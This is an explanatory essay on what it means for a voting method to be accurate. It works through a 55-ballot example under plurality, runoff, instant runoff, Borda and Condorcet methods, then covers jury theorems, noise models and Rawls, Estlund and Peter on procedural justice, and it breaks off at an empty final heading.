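# What accuracy can mean for a voting method when there is no known right winner, and who should define it

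## What does it mean to call a voting method accurate?

A voting method is a rule that turns a set of ballots into a winner or a ranking. Countries use voting methods to elect presidents, committees to hire, and juries of critics to pick the best film of the year. With only two options, there is little dispute about which method to use. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only method for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets extra support only help an option (Malkevitch, 2022, *Making Voting Equitable*). With three or more options, no method stands out in this way, and there are dozens to choose from.

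People who compare voting methods often call one more accurate than another, which suggests that there is a correct winner for a method to pick. But many collective choices have no correct winner, or none that anyone can identify apart from the vote, and then it is unclear what the method's result should be compared with.

### Ballots and methods

A ballot is the information that a voting method takes from each voter. On the most familiar kind, the voter marks one name. On a ranked ballot, the voter lists the options from best to worst. Other ballots let voters approve several options or grade each one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that a ranking can express either what the voter would like to happen or which options the voter judges to be better.

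Under plurality, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins. A top-two runoff, which France uses to elect its president, adds a second contest between the two leading options if neither has a majority. With ranked ballots, officials can work out that second contest without calling the voters back. Instant runoff, which American campaigners usually call ranked choice voting, eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, transfers each of its ballots to the next remaining option on that ballot, and repeats until some option has a majority.

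The Borda count gives each option points for its position on each ballot and elects the option with the highest total. With five options, a first place earns 4 points, a second place 3, and so on down to 0 for last.

Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, preferred to compare the options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in one-to-one majority comparisons. There may not be one. If three voters rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. So a method that elects the Condorcet winner also needs a fallback rule for such cycles.

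All of this assumes that ballots show what voters really think. A voter votes sincerely by casting the ballot that best reflects their opinion, and strategically by casting the ballot they expect to bring the best result, given how they think others will vote. Someone who likes a minor candidate best but votes for whichever of the two front-runners they prefer is voting strategically.

### Fifty-five ballots, five winners

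Malkevitch's *Who Should Win This Election* (1999), a classroom handout, asks students to pick a winner from 55 ballots over five options. The ballots are these:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

Under plurality A wins, with 18 first choices against 12 for B, 10 for C, 9 for D and 6 for E.

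In a top-two runoff, A faces B. The 37 voters who did not rank A first all ranked A last, so they prefer B, and B wins 37 to 18.

Instant runoff eliminates E first, and four of its six ballots go to B and two to C. A then has 18 votes, B has 16, C has 12 and D has 9. D is eliminated next, and all nine of its ballots go to C, which now has 21. B is now last and is eliminated. All 16 of its ballots go to C, because any other candidates those voters ranked above C had already been eliminated. C beats A by 37 to 18.

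The Borda count and the Condorcet winner are easier to find from a table comparing every pair of options. Each cell gives the number of voters who prefer the option on the left to the option at the top.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| **B** | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| **C** | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| **D** | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | 136 |
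| **E** | 37 | 33 | 36 | 28 | – | 134 |

The totals are the Borda scores, since an option earns one point on a ballot for each option below it. D wins with 136 points to E's 134. But E is the Condorcet winner, beating A, B and C comfortably and D by 28 to 27. (Malkevitch's worked answers mistakenly give 37 to 18 for E against D.) D loses to E by one vote but beats C by 43 to 12, and the wide margin outweighs the narrow defeat in the Borda total. If one of the twelve voters with BEDCA had put D above E, D would have been both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner.

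There is a case for each of the five winners, so the ballots alone don't settle which method was accurate. A has the most first choices, although 37 of the 55 voters rank it last. B beats A in a runoff between the two options with the most first choices. C wins if the option with the fewest first choices is eliminated in each round. D has the best average position, and E beats every other option head to head. *We Have a Winner!*, a University of Kentucky worksheet built on the same ballots, has students find a reasonable way of deciding the election that makes each option win, and this can be done for all five. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* concludes that the winner cannot simply be the people's choice when the same ballots produce a different winner under each rule.

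Voting methods can also pick different winners in electorates less tailored than classroom examples. In *The Story Your Ballot Doesn't Tell*, Haensch (2026) spread voters along a left–right line in the proportions of a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, with each voter preferring the nearest of three candidates. The left candidate won under plurality, the centre candidate under the Borda count and the right candidate under instant runoff. Haensch chose where the candidates stood, so the example shows that such splits are possible with a realistic public but is little evidence of how common they are.

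Different voting methods can pick different winners in real elections. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, the Democrat Mary Peltola won under instant runoff (ranked choice), while the Republican Nick Begich, a broadly acceptable compromise, would almost certainly have won a Borda count. In an Oakland school board race the same year, the ranked choice winner was not the candidate who would have won under both plurality and a top-two runoff, though *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls it rare for ranked choice and a top-two runoff to disagree. Much of the time, then, the choice of method makes no difference to who wins. When it does, Haensch thinks mathematics can only show what each system prioritises, not which one is right.

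### Thermometers and weather forecasts

The word "accuracy" causes less trouble in the science of measurement. The JCGM's *measurement accuracy*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value. A pan of water has a temperature before anyone measures it, so two people who disagree about which of their thermometers is better can check both against a more reliable one.

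Forecasts can be checked in the same way, but only after the event. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research gives an example using an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster correctly predicted rain on 82 days and no rain on 222, so 304 of the 365 forecasts were right, an accuracy of 83%. The rain gauge may be slightly off, but the forecast had no effect on whether it rained.

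People can still disagree about how to score the forecasts. Rain fell on only 105 of those days, so a forecaster who predicted dry weather every day would have been right 71% of the time while knowing nothing. Meteorologists have devised many alternative scores for this reason. They disagree about how to measure a forecast's error, but they all accept that it should be measured against the actual weather.

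The 55 ballots come with no independent measurement to check the result against. Some votes can be checked, at least in principle. Whether a defendant committed the crime is a fact before any juror votes, and the jury theorem, an old result about when majorities get such questions right, assumes that kind of fact. It is much less obvious that there is a comparable fact when the five options are candidates for mayor or places to hold a party.

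### How voting reformers use the word

Campaigners for new voting methods often talk about accuracy. The Equal Vote Coalition, an American nonprofit, wants elections to "accurately reflect the will of the people". It promotes STAR (Score Then Automatic Runoff) voting, in which voters give each candidate from zero to five stars. The two candidates with the highest totals become finalists, and each ballot then counts as one vote for the finalist that voter scored higher. The coalition gives plurality a D for accuracy on the report card in its *Voting Methods*.

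The Equal Vote Coalition's *Election Accuracy* goes further and reports that instant runoff elects the "correct winner" 80 to 91% of the time. These figures come from simulated scores on Voter Satisfaction Efficiency, which measures how much of the achievable satisfaction a method delivers, so they are a different kind of number from the forecaster's 83%. A score of 80% does not mean that the method picked the best candidate in 80 elections out of 100.

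The coalition also uses more than one definition of the correct winner. At different points it is the Condorcet winner, the candidate with the highest ratings, the candidate nearest the ideological centre of the electorate, or the candidate who would leave as many voters as possible as satisfied as possible. These will often be the same person, but the coalition admits that they can differ. It also admits that when the order of voters' preferences and the strength of their support favour different candidates, who should have won may become a philosophical question. This seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with reporting a percentage of correct winners.

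The Center for Election Science's *Why CES Advocates for Approval Voting Instead of RCV* uses the word in another sense. The center campaigns for approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and it lists accurate results among its criteria. By accurate, it means that the count is simple, quick to repeat and hard to get wrong. Accuracy in this sense does have a right answer, which is the total that a faultless count of the ballots would give. But all five winners above came from faultless counts, so this kind of accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them.

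Both organisations are advocates, and each finds that its own method does well on accuracy as it understands the term. Their evidence may still be good, but readers need to know which meaning of accuracy each organisation is using.

### The four parts of an accuracy claim

To check a claim that one voting method is more accurate than another, a reader needs to know the target, the measure of closeness to it, the range of elections averaged over, and the assumption about how voters behave. The target and the measure together form an accuracy criterion. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (Mukherjee, 2026) describes a computer program for comparing electoral systems and is unusually explicit about all four.

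Mukherjee places voters and candidates on a square map with an economic axis and a social one. The target is the geometric median of the voters, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. As Mukherjee says, any simulation needs some reference point, but the choice affects which methods count as accurate. The program also includes an invented system, the Fractional Ballot, which divides each voter's influence among the candidates by nearness and then takes the weighted average of the candidates' positions. Versions of it came closest to the target in most of the electorates tested, as one would expect of a system designed to find the centre. Mukherjee offers it as a theoretical benchmark, not as a proposal for real elections. Someone who thinks an election should install the candidate favoured by the largest group would not count nearness to the centre as accuracy. The following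 sections consider other targets, from a truth that doesn't depend on the votes to what voters would want if they knew more.

Mukherjee's measure is the straight-line distance between the outcome and the median, so it separates near misses from large ones, while a hit-or-miss measure would treat every wrong winner alike. If E is the target in the 55-ballot election, plurality and the Borda count both miss it. A hit-or-miss measure would score them the same, even though plurality's winner, A, lost to E head-to-head by nineteen votes and Borda's winner, D, lost by one. Even a precise measure can measure the wrong thing. In the single-winner version of the Fractional Ballot, the candidate nearest the weighted average takes office, but the program scores the average itself, so the score doesn't directly measure how far the elected candidate is from the median.

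The range of elections matters because the differences between methods depend on the electorate. In one of Mukherjee's eight scenarios, with a single broad consensus, the Borda count, score voting (the highest average grade wins) and a Condorcet method all produced winners 0.049 from the median, on a map one unit wide. In a polarised electorate with two clusters, plurality, the top-two runoff and instant runoff all elected the larger cluster's candidate, 0.232 from the median, while the best of the standard systems came within 0.028. A method's average over many elections therefore depends on how many of them are polarised. The extreme case is a sample made up mostly of two-candidate races, in which, as the Equal Vote Coalition notes, every method picks the majority's choice and all of them look equally good.

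Finally, Mukherjee assumes that everyone votes sincerely, and the tallies for the 55 ballots rest on the same assumption. Strategic voting can change the winner. Suppose the two voters with ECDBA foresee D's narrow win under the Borda count and move D to the bottom of their ballots. D drops by four points to 132, and E, their favourite, wins with 134. Under plurality, the ten voters who like C best could name B instead, and B would beat A by 22 to 18. The blogger bternarytau cites simulation results by the statistician Jameson Quinn in which the Borda count scores about 97% on Voter Satisfaction Efficiency when all voters are honest and −11% when all are strategic, which is worse than drawing the winner at random.

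## How is accuracy measured when a right answer exists?

Accuracy has its clearest meaning when one option is right whatever the voters think, as in a criminal trial. In 1785 Condorcet worked out how the chance of a right verdict depends on how many people vote and how well each judges.

### The jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is right. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of picking the right option, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so that one voter's mistake reveals nothing about whether the others are mistaken too. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is then

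P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n.

If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, compared with 0.6 for a single voter. With 101 such voters, the probability is about 0.98. By the theorem, P keeps rising as voters join and approaches 1. In a large group, the share of right votes settles close to p, so the majority is almost certainly right if p is above one half. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, a majority of 10,001 voters is right with probability of about 0.98.

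By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three voters is right with probability 0.352, and the majority of 101 with probability about 0.02. Sensible people can be wrong this often, for instance when a witness who seems honest is lying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reports that a huge electorate is almost certain to be right if its members are better than chance on average, even if some judge better than others. But adding weaker voters can make a small group less accurate, and if everyone's competence were known, the most accurate method would give better judges more weight. One person, one vote is the most accurate rule only in special cases, such as when everyone judges equally well. People usually defend it on grounds of fairness,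 or because the better judges are hard to identify.

The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe. Jurors who all want the right verdict may still have a reason not to. One of nine jurors might believe the defendant is guilty but notice that their vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which might be reason enough to vote for acquittal. If all nine reason this way, they acquit someone they all believe is guilty. But each juror's reasoning assumes that the others vote sincerely, which is false if none of them do.

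### Shared mistakes

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other as they vote, but jurors have still heard the same witnesses, and citizens have read the same news. If the evidence misleads one of them, it probably misleads others.

In a simple model of this, each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader. Suppose voters copy the leader a quarter of the time and otherwise judge for themselves, and everyone, including the leader, judges correctly 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time. But when the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by judging independently and correctly, which has probability 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. Since this is below one half, a large electorate will then almost certainly choose wrongly. Even a million voters are therefore right only about 60% of the time, when the leader is right, which makes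 them no more accurate than a single voter.

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that, in general, the guarantee of near-certainty in large groups holds if the probability of copying is below d/(1 + d), where d is the margin by which a voter judging alone is more likely to back the right option than any wrong one. In the example, d is 0.2, so the limit is one sixth. Karge also shows that when the leader and voters are equally competent, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the copying probability. A correlation of 1/36, less than 3%, is therefore enough to remove the guarantee in the example.

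Some kinds of dependence between voters do less damage. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proved that large groups still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how much their errors move together, becomes small as the group grows. This can happen when people influence only a few neighbours in a social network. Negative dependence between groups, where errors tend to cancel out, can even raise a majority's accuracy, a result that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) credits to the political scientist Krishna Ladha.

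Some of the clearest measurements of shared error come from panels of AI models. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a tool that classifies speakers at council meetings by majority vote among three AI classifiers, all running on the same underlying model. Individually, the classifiers were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 87.7% of the time.

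Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely ahead of its best member at 71.8%. In a simulation where the models' errors were independent, the panel was right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The correct answer for each item was the majority label among 100 human annotators, so accuracy here means agreement with another vote.

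Taking the shared evidence as given restores independence on paper, because once the testimony is known, one juror's mistake reveals little more about another's. But it is then no longer safe to assume that each juror is better than chance, because in some trials the evidence points the wrong way. The Stanford entry calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and offers a theorem with the weaker assumption that voters are more often good judges than bad ones. Accuracy still rises with the size of the group, but it levels off at roughly the probability that the evidence points the right way. If the evidence does so in nine trials out of ten, an enormous jury will be right about nine times out of ten.

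### More than two options

The theorem extends to more than two options under plurality voting. If voters are independent and equally competent, each only needs to be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, even if they are right less than half the time. Suppose there are three options, and each voter picks the right one with probability 0.4 and each wrong one with probability 0.3. Among 10,000 voters, the right option would likely get about 4,000 votes and each wrong one about 3,000.

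Plurality counts only the first choice on a ranked ballot, but the lower rankings may also contain information about the correct answer. Deciding how much each part of the ballot should count requires a noise model, which is an assumption about how likely each ballot is, given the correct answer. A maximum likelihood method then picks the answer under which the ballots cast are most probable.

Suppose that 14 voters, each right with probability 0.7, vote 8 to 6 for option X over option Y. If X is right, the probability of those votes is 0.7⁸ × 0.3⁶. If Y is right, it is 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁸. The first probability is 5.4 times the second, so X is the maximum likelihood answer, and majority rule is the maximum likelihood method when there are two options. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that X has an 84.5% chance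 of being right, assuming X and Y were equally plausible before the vote. Without that assumption, the maximum likelihood answer need not be the most probable one. Only the margin matters in this model, so a vote of 5,001 to 4,999 would justify the same confidence as 8 to 6.

### Three noise models for the 55 ballots

Suppose that one of the five options in Malkevitch's 55-ballot election is right, and that each ballot is an independent attempt to identify it. With five options, many noise models are possible, and they can lead to different winners.

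In one model, voters have some ability to spot the right option but none to rank the others. They put the right option first with probability 1/3 and each of the other four with probability 1/6, then fill in the rest of the ballot at random. The remaining four options can be ordered in 24 ways, so a ballot with A first has probability 1/3 × 1/24 if A is right and 1/6 × 1/24 if A is wrong. It is therefore twice as probable if A is right. The probability of all 55 ballots is the product of their separate probabilities, so if a given option is right, that probability is proportional to 2 raised to the number of voters who put that option first. That is 2¹⁸ for A and 2¹² for B, the runner-up. The ballots are 64 times as probable if A is right as if B is, and A is the most likely answer. The options would rank in the same order however small the right option's extra chance of being put first.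 A's 37 last places do not count against it, because everything below the first choice is random in this model.

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) constructs a model in which the lower places count too. A ballot's probability doubles with each Borda point it gives the right option. With five options, the right one comes first with probability 16/31, second with 8/31, and then 4/31, 2/31 and 1/31. Multiplying the ballots' probabilities adds their exponents, which are Borda points, so if a given option is right, the probability of all 55 ballots is proportional to 2 raised to that option's Borda total: 2¹³⁶ for D, 2¹³⁴ for E and 2⁷² for A. The ballots are four times as probable if D is right as if E is. The same proof works for any method that gives a fixed number of points for each position.

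Condorcet's own model assumes that the options have a true ranking and that a voter orders each pair correctly with a fixed probability p above one half. If the voter's answers form a cycle, the voter starts again. Each pair on which a ballot disagrees with the true ranking multiplies the ballot's probability by (1 − p)/p, which is less than one. The most likely true ranking is therefore the one with the fewest disagreements, counted over all pairs and all ballots. Condorcet solved the cases of two and three options, but the general solution remained obscure for two centuries, until *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) worked it out. The solution is a method that the mathematician John Kemeny had proposed in 1959.

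On the 55 ballots, Kemeny's method gives the ranking EDCBA, which has 194 disagreements out of a possible 550. Swapping D and E gives 195, so E, the Condorcet winner, ranks first by a margin of one disagreement.

Young points out that the option at the top of the likeliest ranking is not always the likeliest to be best, because an option's chance of being best is the sum of the probabilities of all the rankings that put it first. The Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option, even under Condorcet's own model. This also happens with the 55 ballots. If voters order each pair correctly 60% of the time, E is more likely than D to be the best option, by about three to two. If they do so only 51% of the time, D is slightly more likely.

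The table gives each option's chance of being right under the three models, assuming all possible answers were equally plausible before the vote.

| | First-choice model | Borda model | Pairwise model, p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 98% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| **B** | 1.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| **C** | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| **D** | 0.2% | 80% | 40% |
| **E** | under 0.1% | 20% | 60% |

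Each of these winners comes from a method that is the most accurate for its model, meaning that no other method has a better chance of finding the right answer if the model is correct and all answers are equally plausible beforehand. But someone who adopts the first-choice model will be 98% sure of A, while someone who adopts the Borda model will think A almost impossible. They use the same ballots and the same arithmetic, but make different assumptions about how voters make mistakes.

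### Methods without a noise model

Conitzer and Sandholm also asked which common voting methods are maximum likelihood methods for at least one noise model. They considered only models in which ballots are independent given the right answer and every voter has the same error probabilities. Plurality and the Borda count have such models, as shown above, but several other well-known methods do not.

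The proof relies on the fact that if two independent batches of ballots each make A the most likely answer, A must also be the most likely answer for both batches combined. Instant runoff does not meet this requirement. Suppose that in one batch of 13 ballots, three voters rank the options CAB, four ABC and six BAC. C is eliminated first, its three ballots go to A, and A beats B by 7 to 6. A second batch is the same except that B and C are swapped, so A wins again. But when the batches are combined, B and C have nine first choices each and A has eight, so A is eliminated first.

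Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs, three methods that always elect a Condorcet winner, also fail. Instant runoff does qualify if the aim is to find a true ranking of all the options and its ranking is taken as the reverse of the order of elimination. On the 55 ballots, instant runoff's ranking is CABDE, which puts the Condorcet winner last. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) summarises later work that established exactly which ranking methods are maximum likelihood methods.

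This test of quality is weaker than it may seem. Conitzer and Sandholm show that without the independence requirement every method passes, because one can define a noise model in which that method always gives the right answer. Even with the requirement, a method may pass under a noise model that doesn't describe actual voters. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open how reasonable their own models are.

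Other researchers have looked for methods that depend less on one model. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) asked how many ballots a method needs to recover the true ranking. Under Condorcet's pairwise model, no method needs fewer than Kemeny's, while the number plurality needs grows exponentially with the number of options. Plurality is at a disadvantage here because the task is to recover the whole ranking. The researchers note that earlier work in a different setting found plurality close to the best possible method for finding a single right option. They also proved that two broad families of methods, one based on pairwise majorities and the other on positions, would find the true ranking under many noise models if the number of voters were unlimited.

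*Voting rules as error-correcting codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick, 2016) does not use probabilities, because the right noise model can be hard to identify. It assumes only a limit on the ballots' average distance from the true ranking. Given that limit, one can always find a ranking no more than twice that limit from the true one, however few people vote. On two real datasets, the paper's method beat many well-known voting methods, provided the assumed limit was a reasonable overestimate. The method still assumes that a true ranking exists, and it needs some idea of how wrong the voters are.

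### Answers that are numbers

Sometimes the right answer is a quantity. At an English country fair, the statistician Francis Galton obtained about 800 guesses at the weight of an ox. The median, or middle guess when they are sorted by size, was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198 pounds.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a jury theorem for the median rule, under which the group adopts its members' median judgment. They call a voter competent if the chance of guessing too high and the chance of guessing too low are each below one half. A competent voter may rarely be exactly right. But if voters are competent, independent and alike in their error probabilities, the chance that the median is exactly right rises toward 1 as the group grows. The logic of the original theorem applies twice, because the median is too high only if most voters guessed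 too high, and the same holds for guessing too low.

The theorem also covers several linked questions, whose median answers can be inconsistent. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers and GDP. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion, so at least one of the three medians must be wrong. Under the theorem's assumptions, such inconsistencies become very unlikely in large groups.

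Dietrich and List consider those assumptions "very unrealistic", mainly because people share evidence that is sometimes misleading. Their second theorem allows for this, and its result matches the one for juries. If people tend to be competent on a question, larger groups are more accurate, but their accuracy usually stays below some limit short of 100%.

### When voters want different things

All of these results assume that a right answer exists and that voters make errors in a particular way. Conitzer and Sandholm say their results apply only when ballots are noisy estimates of which option is really better, not when voters want different things and need a good compromise. People disagree about whether political choices ever have a right answer of that kind.

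Suppose the 55 voters are choosing a place for a party and each ranks the venues by distance from home, so nobody has made a mistake. Each noise model will still produce a most likely answer, because the formulas work on any set of ballots, but there is no correct answer to find. The ballots can give some sign of this. All 55 voters rank A either first or last, but if any of the three models and its most likely answer were correct, we would expect at least half of them to rank A somewhere in between. The pattern looks much more like two groups with different preferences than 55 attempts to answer the same question.

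People who want different things can still be wrong about what is good for them, so a jury theorem can sometimes apply to them. The Stanford entry describes results in which each voter tries to pick the option that serves their own interests but sometimes picks the wrong one. Under suitable assumptions, majority voting then tends to find the option that is better for most people. But somebody has to choose "better for most people" as the standard. An option that is slightly better for 51 people and ruinous for 49 would meet that standard, but anyone who weighs the size of gains and losses would call choosing it a mistake.

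## Can a political choice have a right winner apart from the vote?

People who doubt that a jury theorem can apply to an election often say that elections have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer independent of the votes. They can mean four different things by this, and what accuracy could mean depends on which one they have in mind.

### Four meanings of "no ground truth"

There may be no fact about who the right winner is. Some people think this about artistic prizes. If half of a film jury prefers the comedy and half prefers the tragedy, then in their view nobody on the jury is making a mistake, and there is nothing further to find out. People can still compare voting methods for fairness, cost or simplicity in such a case, but not for accuracy, because there is no right film to pick.

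There may instead be a right winner whom nobody can identify. Suppose a town wants the mayor who would reduce unemployment most. Presumably one of the candidates would, but nobody will ever find out which, because only one of them gets to govern. As with juries, accuracy here means how often a method picks the right answer. One method may do so more often than another even if nobody can confirm it, so the claim that it is more accurate is meaningful but hard to test.

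A third possibility is that the fact consists of the voters' attitudes. When friends choose a restaurant, the right one may be the one that would please them most. Their attitudes exist before they vote, so a method can miss the right answer. For instance, a ballot with room for only one name doesn't record that half the group can't stand the winner. Accuracy then means that the result matches the voters' attitudes. But somebody first has to decide how to combine different people's attitudes, and the result can depend heavily on that decision, as the 55 ballots showed.

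Finally, the procedure may itself make someone the right winner. A raffle has no rightful winner until a ticket is drawn, and then the winner is whoever holds that ticket. The draw is accurate only in the sense that the organisers ran it properly. An election similarly makes someone mayor. If the law prescribes plurality, A is the lawful winner of the 55-ballot election, and only a miscount or a breach of the rules could change that.

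A single election can raise several of these questions. Mary Peltola was the rightful winner of Alaska's special election in 2022 because officials followed the state's procedure. Whether Alaskans liked her best is a question about their attitudes. Whether she would serve them best depends partly on how the other candidates would have done in office, which nobody could observe. One candidate could still be the best even if nobody can know which.

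### Cakes, trials and bets

The philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether they have an independent standard to meet. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), first published in 1971, distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice.

Perfect procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. Rawls's example is dividing a cake equally. The person who cuts the cake takes the last piece, and so gets the largest possible share by cutting evenly. This assumes that the cutter has a steady hand and wants as much cake as possible.

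A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The right result is to convict the defendant if and only if they committed the crime, but no set of legal rules always achieves this, even when the court follows every rule.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for the right outcome. If people freely make a series of fair bets, in which nobody cheats and nobody can expect to gain on average, then the resulting distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls stresses that the betting has to actually happen. Almost any distribution could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone doesn't make it fair. If elections are like this, D cannot claim office in a town that uses plurality on the grounds that D would have won under the Borda count.

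Rawls considers lawmaking at best an imperfect procedure, because principles of justice set a standard for laws and no constitution can guarantee that legislators will meet it. He says there is "nothing to the view" that what the majority wills is right. He thinks citizens should normally obey the laws a majority passes, but they need not believe those laws are just. He adds that without an independent standard the problem of designing a constitution is not well posed, since the task is to find the just constitution most likely to lead to just laws. Someone looking for the most accurate voting method needs a standard for the same reason.

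But the standard may not single out one answer. Rawls gives the example of how much each generation should save for later ones. The principles of justice rule out the extremes but leave a range of permitted options. Within that range, the majority decides what to do, but its decision does not make the other options wrong. Rawls calls this quasi-pure procedural justice.

This gives accuracy a coarser meaning. Suppose the five options on the 55 ballots are budgets, and only C, D and E are within the permitted range. Plurality chooses A and the top-two runoff chooses B, which are both unjust. Instant runoff, the Borda count and any method that elects the Condorcet winner are equally accurate, though they choose three different budgets.

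### Votes as evidence about justice

In 1986, the philosopher Joshua Cohen set out three conditions for votes to be evidence about a right answer. He was responding to the political scientist William Riker, who had argued that the idea of a popular will was incoherent. Schwartzberg (2015), in *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges*, quotes the conditions. First, there must be a standard of correct decisions, such as an account of justice or the common good, that is independent of current opinion and the outcome of votes. Second, votes must express beliefs about which policies meet that standard, not personal preferences. Third, people must adjust their beliefs as they decide, partly because other people's beliefs are evidence about the right answer.

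On Cohen's account, people voting on whether to raise the minimum wage should ask whether the rise would serve the common good. A café owner who thinks so should vote for it even if it will cost the café money. An owner who votes to protect the café's profits has answered a different question, so that ballot is not evidence about the common good. An owner who votes sincerely and then finds that most of the town disagrees has some reason to reconsider.

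Cohen's own standard was close to Rawls's: equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity, and inequalities only where they benefit the worst off. But Schwartzberg reports that while writing the essay, Cohen doubted that democracy was fundamentally about combining opinions on such a standard. Cohen later developed a theory centred on public discussion.

A different argument for an independent standard starts from the limits of fairness. Estlund (1997), in *The Epistemic Dimension of Democratic Authority*, points out that when people disagree over two options, nothing is fairer than flipping a coin. Adding a debate doesn't change this, because everyone could have their say before someone drew at random from the options that still had a supporter. Estlund assumes that people would have little moral duty to obey a law chosen at random. If so, they must want more from a vote than fairness,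 and Estlund thinks they want a procedure that tends to produce better decisions. That requires a standard for judging decisions other than which option won.

Estlund requires only that the standard be logically independent of the actual procedure, so it can refer to a hypothetical one. For example, what citizens would agree on in an ideal discussion counts as an independent standard, because a real vote can come out differently.

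Proceduralism is the view that a decision is right or legitimate because of how people made it. In Estlund's version, epistemic proceduralism, a democratic decision is legitimate if it comes from a fair procedure that, in terms all reasonable citizens can accept, is better than chance and the best available at finding right answers. A wrong decision can therefore be legitimate, much as a properly conducted trial can end in a binding but mistaken verdict.

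Estlund contrasts this with correctness theories, on which a decision is legitimate only if it is right. Even a well-run democracy will pass many wrong laws, and all of them would be illegitimate under a correctness theory. Correctness theories can also require too much of people who lose a vote. Rousseau held that outvoted citizens should conclude that they were mistaken about the general will, which is what all citizens will in common. Estlund replies that reasonable citizens may refuse to surrender their moral judgment to anyone. In his view, they can accept a law as legitimate and still believe it is unjust.

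Even a perfectly accurate method might not be legitimate. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Social Epistemology*, imagine an Oracle of Delphi that always tells the truth. A society that did whatever the oracle recommended would never make a mistake, but it would not be a democracy.

### Giving up the independent standard

Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, agrees with Estlund that democracy can produce knowledge but does not think this requires an independent standard of correctness. If there is a correct answer, someone must be wrong whenever disagreement persists. Peter thinks that treating lasting disagreement only as error misses how useful it can be, since dissenters often point out problems that others have not understood. People also have good reasons for different views of a good society, and Peter argues that respecting this means giving them all a part in judging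 the alternatives.

In Peter's view, a decision is legitimate if it comes from a discussion that is fair both politically and epistemically. For epistemic fairness, Peter draws on four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino proposed for science. There must be public forums for criticism, participants must respond to criticism, they must have public standards to appeal to, and nobody's views should carry extra weight because of wealth or power. A council that caps rents without hearing from tenants or landlords fails these conditions. If a council meets them all, Peter sees no further question of whether it found the correct cap.

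Peter also replies to the coin-flip argument by saying that flipping a coin skips the discussion in which people form their preferences and decide what belongs on the agenda. This reply works against a coin flip that replaces discussion, but one of Estlund's coin flips happens after the discussion, so Peter still needs a reason to count votes at the end instead of drawing lots.

Estlund had also argued that a procedure can respond to the better reasons only if some reasons are better by an independent standard. Peter can answer that a good reason is simply one that survives fair criticism. But then Peter cannot say that a faultless discussion ended in the wrong decision, and people do seem to say this.

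Schwartzberg proposes a compromise called judgment democracy. Votes still express judgments rather than mere preferences, but the case for democracy no longer depends on a standard of correctness or on majorities being reliable. This approach treats voters as people with opinions worth counting, but it gives no way to rank voting methods by accuracy.

### Can a vote be morally mistaken?

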